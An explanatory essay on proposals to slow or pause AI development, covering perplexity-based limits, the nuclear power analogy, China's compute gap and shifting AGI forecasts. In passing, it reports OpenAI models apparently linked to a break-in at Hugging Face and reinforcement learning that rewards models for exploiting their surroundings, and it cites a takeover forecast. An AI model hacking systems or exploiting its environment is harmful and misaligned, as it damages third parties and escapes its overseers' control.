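Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower AI development. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. Earlier that year Gallup, which doesn't campaign on the issue, found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development.

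These surveys came before the break-ins, so support for a pause may be higher now. But respondents could say yes without having to give up a tool they use at work or accept that China might get ahead. Politicians respond more to issues that decide votes, and AI may be becoming one. Fortune reports that possible presidential candidates rushed out AI plans in September, and that Senator Sanders attended a conference on the subject alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

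### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Companies could also stop voluntarily. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

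That argument is reasonable, but every leading lab can make it, and if they all do, none will stop. In November more than 1,000 people signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's pauses later in the year showed that a lab can stop some work on its own, at least for a few weeks.

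With his September call to "pace the frontier", Amodei tried to solve this problem by having everyone slow down together. He still wants AGI. Hattiangadi and colleagues say the proposal is meant to avoid a catastrophe on the way to an AGI that would eliminate disease and solve the climate crisis. They consider the race to build AGI a bigger threat than AGI itself because of the energy the race uses.

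### Perplexity as a speed limit

To slow down together, companies need a shared measure of their progress. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The developer measures it after pretraining, on text kept out of training. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents.

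If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next at position *i*, and there are *N* tokens, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76.

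Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

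Companies might not have long to agree. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

A limit on perplexity would cover improvements in method that a limit on computing power would miss. If a lab finds a way to get better predictions from the same chips, its model's perplexity falls even though its computing power hasn't changed. A METR employee made this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), and added that perplexity might not be exactly the right measure.

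OpenAI's leaders soon backed the idea. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would be "evolving", and developers could go beyond each one by showing they had adequate safeguards. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

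In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a limit could hold for years if a company must solve a hard safety problem before passing it. But much depends on who judges the safeguards, and The Rupture Brief notes that the essay names no outside verifier. The plan would also allow AGI, since its limits concern how far AI may go beyond people.

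### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit if developers use no other measure.

The main problem with a limit on loss is that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can greatly improve a model without changing the base model's loss. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss would apply equally to both. It would also give labs a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. As the summer's incidents showed, reinforcement learning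 can reward a model for exploiting its surroundings.

Kaplan also worries that labs could game the measure. Even if they didn't, their scores would be hard to compare, because each lab tests its models on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. For example, suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.5 for that word. If one divides the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.5.

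A simple solution to this particular problem is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Labs would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on, which an outside evaluator could keep secret. Kaplan's post raises the idea of putting evaluators inside the labs.

Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap, using models anyone can download. Among those whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as they did among the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds at the leading labs, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. AGI that was four years away would then be nearly eight years away. The delay could be shorter,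 since labs that had reached the cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

### What happened to nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best-known case of a working technology that cost and rules held back. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though it released little radiation. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded, killing about 30 people within months and spreading radioactive material across Europe.

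American utilities had begun to lose interest in reactors before either accident. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and borrowing had become expensive. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. After Three Mile Island, regulators demanded changes to plants already under construction. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that the typical American reactor completed after the accident cost nearly three times as much as the typical one completed before it.

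Nobody banned nuclear power in the United States, and builders finished many of the plants they had started. But the next two reactors that a utility ordered and completed, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, didn't start up until 2023 and 2024. Together they cost about $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion.

The table gives the approximate number of reactors each country had in operation.

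| Country | End of 1979 | End of 1990 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69 | 112 | 94 |
| France | 15 | 56 | 57 |
| South Korea | 1 | 9 | 26 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Italy | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. France kept building because it had little oil or gas of its own and had decided after the 1973 oil crisis to rely on reactors. A single state-owned utility built a few designs repeatedly, and local opponents had little power to stop it. South Korea also had to import its fuel and repeated its designs, and its construction costs fell. China began later, with state finance and fast-growing demand for electricity. Even the Soviet Union kept the other three reactors at Chernobyl running, and Ukraine closed the last of them only in 2000.

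The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, is probably the closest parallel to an AGI that works but that nobody is allowed to use. Its owner finished it in the 1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators required an evacuation plan for the surrounding area, and the local government refused to take part in one because it thought evacuation was impossible. The plant ran only in low-power tests, and in 1989 the owner agreed to close it.

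AI companies could face something similar if every new model needs a safety case and local authorities refuse permission for data centres. The cost of complying might stop a project that no law forbids. But the comparison is weaker because France's reactors supplied electricity mostly to France, so Americans got little from them. Only one country would have to keep developing AI for AGI to exist, and a company there could copy its model in minutes and offer it over the internet to any country that allows it.

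### If only one country stops

Casar told reporters that some people in the tech industry object to an American pause without an international agreement because they fear AGI would arrive in China instead. China's shortage of advanced chips is evidence both for and against that outcome.

It suggests, first, that an American halt would cause a real delay. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Suppose that Colossus 2 stopped growing and that the capacity at Horinger doubled every nine months, roughly the recent pace for worldwide sales of AI computing power. It would catch up after:

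log₂(1/0.07) × 9 months ≈ 35 months

If better methods also halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, the wait would be about 20 months. These figures are very rough. They compare two sites, and a Chinese company could combine several sites or rent computing power abroad. Huawei might also be unable to make chips that quickly.

However, Chinese developers have done well despite the shortage. Their best freely available models are only some months behind the leading American ones, a much smaller gap than the difference in computing power would suggest. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, says that Huawei's newest chips already handle a substantial part of the traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a model is easier than training one, but this work gives Huawei a large customer and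 a reason to improve its chips.

The gap is so small partly because Chinese labs can learn from American models and published research. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would have less to learn from, and the American lead might turn out to be longer than it looks. So if China kept going, an American halt alone would probably delay AGI by several months to three years. Several countries would have to regulate AI to justify the 30% risk of derailment that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed.

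China might not keep going, though. Its government highly values political stability and might limit AI for its own reasons. Politicians who disagree about much else used Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September to ask for a deal on AI. Senator Sanders wanted it to include a ban on superintelligence, while Representative Ro Khanna asked for basic inspections and safety standards. The chip shortage would make such a deal easier to enforce, since very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide.

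Enforcement would get harder over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 100 in ten years, and inspectors would have trouble finding 100 chips.

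## What AI researchers forecast, and whether incidents changed it

It matters when AGI would arrive if nobody stopped it, because a ban is easier to enforce for five years than for fifty. Researchers and professional forecasters have given dates from 2027 to 2116. Some of that spread reflects disagreement, but much of it comes from how the questions were worded.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

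In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked about AGI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Grace's team told both groups to consider whether the machines were feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt them.

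These results don't fit together. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. For any year *t*:

P(all occupations by t) ≥ P(all tasks by t)

A 50% chance of automating every task by 2047 implies at least a 50% chance of automating every occupation by then. But the group asked about occupations gave only a 20% chance even by 2079, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of the forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

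Grace and colleagues could not say for certain what caused the gap between the task and occupation forecasts, but the questions differed in more than that one word. The occupation group first gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and picturing a robot surgeon may have made them more cautious than thinking about "tasks" in general. Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so only the occupation group had a reason to allow for a war or a depression. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, whatever machines could do, or may not have thought very carefully.

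The task forecast had moved 13 years closer since a similar survey in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Changing the question's wording shifted the forecast five times as much as the year between the surveys did, so a median date for AGI means very little without the definition used.

### What the doubts about scaling covered

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in 2025. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics often cite this figure, but the question covered only current approaches. A researcher who expected a newly invented design to reach AGI in 2032 would have given the same answer as one who thought AGI was impossible.

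The approaches have also changed since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and checked which curve best predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3. Developers made these by adding a great deal of reinforcement learning to language models. It is debatable whether that counts as scaling an existing approach or as a new one. Even if the 76% were right about larger models trained only to predict text, that would tell us little about AGI, because developers have added other kinds of training.

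### What the expert panel expected in spring 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered its question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that a system meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if this happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047.

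All these dates assume that the panel recognises AGI this century. Multiplying the chance by a given year by 0.8, the forecast chance that this happens, gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" is clearly too strong a summary.

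The question is also about agreement, which makes it possible to score the forecast without a perfect test for AGI. The panel could fail to recognise a system that meets the definition, or could agree too early. Suppose someone thinks there is an 85% chance that a qualifying system will exist before 2100, a 90% chance that the panel will recognise it if it does, and a 20% chance that the panel will wrongly agree if it doesn't. That person should answer:

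0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 ≈ 80%

The remaining 20% covers every way the panel might not agree. AGI might be technically impossible, arrive after 2100, or cost more than five times as much as human labour. A government might ban its sale, or the panellists might argue about it indefinitely. The median expert gives all these possibilities together only a 20% chance, so the survey is evidence that most experts consider AGI feasible. It doesn't show how they would divide the 20% among technical, economic and legal obstacles.

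This type of question is easy to misinterpret, and the institute itself misinterpreted the answers to one in an earlier survey. In 2025 it asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected its report after critics pointed out that a forecast of a vote share is not a probability. For example, a pollster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

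Panellists had, on average, raised their forecasts of AI's impact even before the summer's incidents. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

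### Other forecasters before July

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, were earlier. In February 2026 its users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, 80,000 Hours reports. In 2020 their median date was 50 years away. But both of the 2026 dates were two years later than those forecast a year before.

Metaculus's definition of AGI requires a single system to pass a long conversation test, score well on knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car. 80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict and too loose. A system that could do any office job would fail if it couldn't control a robot, while one that passed might be unable to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't have to control a robot. That forecast stood at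 February 2028, more than five years earlier than the forecast for the stricter definition, according to *Futures of Intelligence February 2026 Vol. IV* (2026).

Superforecasters have changed their minds more than most. In a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT came out, they gave a 21% chance of AGI by 2050. In 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave a roughly 40% chance by 2047. The definitions of AGI differ, so the increase isn't an exact measure of how far opinion moved, but the newer definition is demanding too.

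### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes its forecasts several times a year, so its views before and after the incidents can be compared. It became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

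For most of 2026 the group concentrated on an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a lower bar than AGI. The table gives the median dates of two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main evidence for the change |
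|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Starting point for the year |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and more useful coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Faster coding and growing revenue |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first change partly to Opus 4.6, which impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

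In August the group preferred a method that starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. If *U* is today's speed-up, *U** is the speed-up an automated coder would provide, and the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is:

d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were a speed-up of 2 now, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The wait is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's speed-up, which is hard to measure. Lifland and colleagues note that a METR study had found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and from 1.04 to spring 2030. With a speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date is November 2027.

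Surveys of AI companies' own staff give much higher numbers. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them four times as fast. But in a May review of the company's risk report, METR (2026) thought an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were crude, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions poorly.

Kokotajlo and Lifland saw the same evidence, but their August forecasts differed by more than two years, and their uncertainty differed even more. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

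### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

By the spring, people who followed AI closely suspected that progress had sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell. Anthropic's Mythos model looked like a jump, but was only one data point and might have reflected an unusually large increase in computing power.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They compared the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. Progress on the index was 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice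 as Fast* (2026).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR judged the overall figure to be "around twice", but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where AI already does best.

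METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. That answers one of Todd's main doubts. METR's guess was that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Taking 80% of the extra speed gives:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

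So AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the 1.4 figure, the same sum gives about 1.3.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter. METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

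Anthropic has reasons to prefer both high and low estimates of how much AI speeds up its progress. Investors like fast progress, and the company was about to sell shares. But its safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, so a figure just under two is convenient. In August its public risk report said that AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and conceded that it might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

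### From a faster pace to a date

The day after METR published its estimate, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the estimate implied a much larger speed-up for Anthropic's researchers. AI improves through more computing power and better methods, and researchers' work mainly affects the methods. If computing power normally provides a third of progress and keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If computing power normally provides half, methods have to improve three times as fast.

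Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and a faster researcher doesn't get more of it. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour:

discoveries ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Labour has to increase four to nine times to make discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the increase needed today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of 12.

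A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with some of Anthropic's other data. In August the company reported that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. Even if that work took no time at all, people would have to work more than seven times as fast on the other 74% to make the whole ten times faster. The share may have risen by October, and AI does help with the rest. But the mismatch is a reason to suspect that the true acceleration is nearer the bottom of METR's range, or that something besides AI's help is raising the scores.

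The AI Futures Project largely accepted the estimate. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A company would choose such a system alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Such AI would be much closer to AGI than an automated coder is.

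Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach 2027. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement gives the second half of 2027, and so does extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does. Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. These methods rely largely on data from one company during one unusual year, so an error in that data could move all the dates together.

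METR's estimate persuaded other people too. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports both views. Mowshowitz himself thinks some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

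### Did the break-ins change anyone's forecast?

The expert panel answered its survey ten weeks before OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in, and the Metaculus forecasts are from February, so neither can show any effect of the summer's incidents.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates closer both before and after July. Its August update came less than four weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts because of data on coding and revenue, and did not count the break-in as a reason to expect slower progress. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, came closest to doing so when he said that problems with AI systems' judgement and alignment might hold back automated coding. The failures behind the incidents could delay AGI in this way, but Halstead thought the measured speed-ups should already reflect the effect.

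METR's estimate was the biggest single influence on the group in November. Cotra called METR's findings a much more important update about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack.

The attack made little difference to forecasts partly because it did not much surprise people who measure AI's abilities. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack.

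The other reason is that the forecasts leave out the main way in which an incident could delay AGI. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technology allows. If a break-in led governments to ban large training runs tomorrow, the group would not have to change its conditional dates at all. A forecast of what will actually happen needs the chance of a slowdown as well. Suppose someone gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall chance is:

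0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%

If another serious incident raised the chance of a slowdown to 60%, the overall chance would fall to 30%, even though the technology had not changed. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction and expects later dates if the labs or governments act together. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no slowdown, but they are calling for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

The prominent forecasters who changed their dates in November moved them closer because of evidence about the speed of research. But many researchers who don't publish forecasts may have become more doubtful after the summer.

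### How good these forecasters have been

AI researchers have a long history of optimism. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 40 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which had not happened by 1985.

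Recent surveys have often erred in the other direction, predicting advances too late. In 2022, researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in about 2027. A year later they changed this to 2025, although 80,000 Hours points out that AI could arguably do it already. In 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The next year, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased AI model to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers in Grace's survey gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. They may still be right, but few forecasters who follow the labs closely would give such a low figure now.

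The predictions in *AI 2027* have a mixed record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted speed. They revised this to about 75% in July. They had expected a score of 85% on a popular programming test by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. But OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast, and several of their descriptions of AI agents, including how unreliable the agents would be, were fairly accurate.

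By November, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, according to METR's figures. The group's own model had not predicted this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and have tried to work out why, but have reached no strong conclusions. One of their responses was to keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate. This is a sensible use of new evidence, but if the estimate is wrong, the filtered model will be too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

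Every group of forecasters has some selection bias. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to forecast it on Metaculus or join an AI company. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting political and economic events a year or two ahead, which may be poor preparation for predicting something unprecedented decades ahead. Some of their 2022 predictions about the growth of computing power have already proved wrong.

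Company leaders know the most about unreleased models, and their forecasts of recent progress have been more accurate than most, but they also raise money by promising more progress. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI to be better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and the deadline for that prediction is still a year away.

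The AI Futures Project's new forecast can be checked just as early. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and without a deliberate slowdown, the group will have been badly wrong about the date it considered most urgent. If such a system arrived a year or two late, the group would still have been far closer than the researchers who said 2116.
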